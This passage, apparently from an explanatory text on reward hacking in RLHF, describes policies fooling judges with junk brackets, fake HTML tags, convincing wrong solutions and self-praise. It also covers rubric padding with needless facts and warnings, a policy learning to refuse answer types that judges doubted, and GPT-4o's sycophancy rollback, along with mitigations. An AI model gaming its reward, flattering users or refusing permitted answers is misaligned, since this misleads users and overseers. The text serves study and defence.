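
Generative judges can examine an answer in more detail than a scalar model, but reinforcement learning can still exploit their errors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. The judge had the correct answer to each problem and only needed to compare the policy's answer with it. Without safeguards, the judge's scores still rose sharply, while accuracy on the test problems peaked early. The policy had learned to mislead the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags.

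Such tricks are easy to spot, but others aren't. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which also used mathematics problems, found that policies exploited judges with ordinary wrong solutions, which a person looking for strange text would have missed.

Rubrics can reward an answer for mentioning as much as possible. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues that showed this. The rubric-based judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less concise and accurate.

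About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a particular medical fact. An answer could therefore gain points by adding facts, useful or not, and could meet some of the safety criteria by adding a standard warning to see a doctor. In the mortgage example, an answer that listed every possible bank charge would score well on a similar rubric, though few people would want to read it.

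Policies can also fool the judges applying a rubric by writing long, flattering evaluations of their own answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work in which this happened and the researchers added criteria that penalised it. Such criteria help against tricks that someone has already noticed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of the best-documented failures in a released product involved feedback from users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

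OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

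Changing the weights on two reward signals can teach a policy to flatter, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.5 points higher. If the main signal has 90 percent of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.22 higher overall. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.10 higher.

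Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good, and trials with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its release process included no test for it. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

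The trials probably missed the problem because, like the new reward, they depended on what users liked at the time. A user may enjoy hearing that a risky plan is brilliant and regret it a month later. OpenAI said in its first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

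This differs from the failures that Gao and colleagues measured. A reward model could have predicted the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings perfectly and still rewarded flattery, because the ratings were a poor measure of what was good for users.

The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time.

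### Limiting how far the policy moves

The evidence for the KL penalty is mixed. In the mathematics experiment with the small judge, the penalty prevented the worst exploitation. But Gao and colleagues found that policies at the same distance from the starting model had about the same gold score whether or not training had included a penalty. In their experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping earlier. They warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

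A limit on KL divergence also applies equally to good and bad changes. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour. One possible example is ending every answer with a warning to see a doctor.

Early stopping takes little extra work, but the developer needs to know when to stop. To find out, they can save versions of the policy during training and have people compare their outputs with the starting model's. This is better than relying on the proxy reward, which keeps rising after quality starts to fall. With 400 comparisons per version, the standard error of the win rate is 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect most clear declines. Testing five versions would take 2,000 comparisons, about 3 percent of the number in the summarisation dataset.

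*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested gradient regularisation as an alternative to the KL penalty. The method discourages policies where a small change to the policy would cause a large change in reward. It gave better final results than the KL penalty in the mathematics experiment, and allowed a weaker judge to match a stronger one used without it. But it relies on true quality changing gradually as outputs change, which isn't always the case, since a single wrong digit can make a solution worthless.

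### Making the reward harder to exploit

An ensemble is a group of reward models or judges whose scores the developer combines. Suppose three models score an answer 2.0, 2.1 and −1.0. The average is about 1.0, but a cautious developer might use the lowest score, −1.0, because the disagreement suggests the first two may be wrong. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, though one concluded that ensembles do not eliminate it.

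The remaining problem is errors that all the models share. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality, $B$ is the effect of biases such as favouring long answers, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Averaging several judges reduces the noise, but if all of them overrate long answers by 0.5 points, so does the average. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a jury of judges keeps such shared errors. When the judges all doubted a type of answer, the trained policy learned to refuse instead of giving it.

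Ensembles are most useful when their members make different mistakes. An ensemble of models trained on different comparisons, or from different base models, should therefore work better than one whose members differ only in their random starting points. However, in the medical experiments with rubrics, averaging a weak judge with a better one gave worse results than using the better one alone.

Rubrics allow a simpler precaution. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step, so a policy cannot rely on the same few criteria every time. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. This improved results by up to 3 percent on a difficult medical test and up to 7 percent on a research test, as scored by a stronger judge not used in training. These gains are modest, and they are reliable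 only if the stronger judge does not share the training judge's biases.

Fresh rankings address the cause of many of these errors, since they show the reward model what the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer divides training into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta d \log k$$

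Training in four stages would produce 2.4 times the total gain of training with a single reward model, measured at the distance where the single model's gain would peak. This estimate is almost certainly too optimistic, because it assumes that each new reward model works as well as the first and that the distances covered in each stage add up. The researchers had not tested either assumption.

The experiments by Razin and colleagues support a more modest version of the claim. Reward models trained on the policy's own outputs separated those outputs better and ranked them more accurately, even though they did worse on the older dataset. Reward models that were accurate only on the older data were poor guides for training and tended to cause over-optimisation. These results and the endless rallies in Pong make a strong case for fresh rankings. But fresh rankings would not have prevented the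 GPT-4o problem if they had come from the same users clicking the same buttons.

### Reviewing the trained policy

Human review of the finished policy can catch problems that the reward misses, if reviewers look beyond immediate appeal. They might check the facts in a sample of answers, see how the policy responds to a bad plan, or ask users a month later whether its advice helped. None of these checks is perfect, but a policy that exploits the reward is less likely to look good on all of them.

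After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could block a release, even if user trials went well. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes to how it decides on releases may matter as much as the new tests, because expert testers had noticed something wrong with the update and OpenAI had released it anyway.

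Having people look at what a policy does is a useful check on any score. The CoastRunners boat outscored human players, but anyone who watched it going round in circles could see that it had failed. The evidence for human review comes mainly from cases like this one, not from controlled experiments. Reviewers also can't examine every kind of conversation, and a policy that has learned to write convincing mistakes may fool them.
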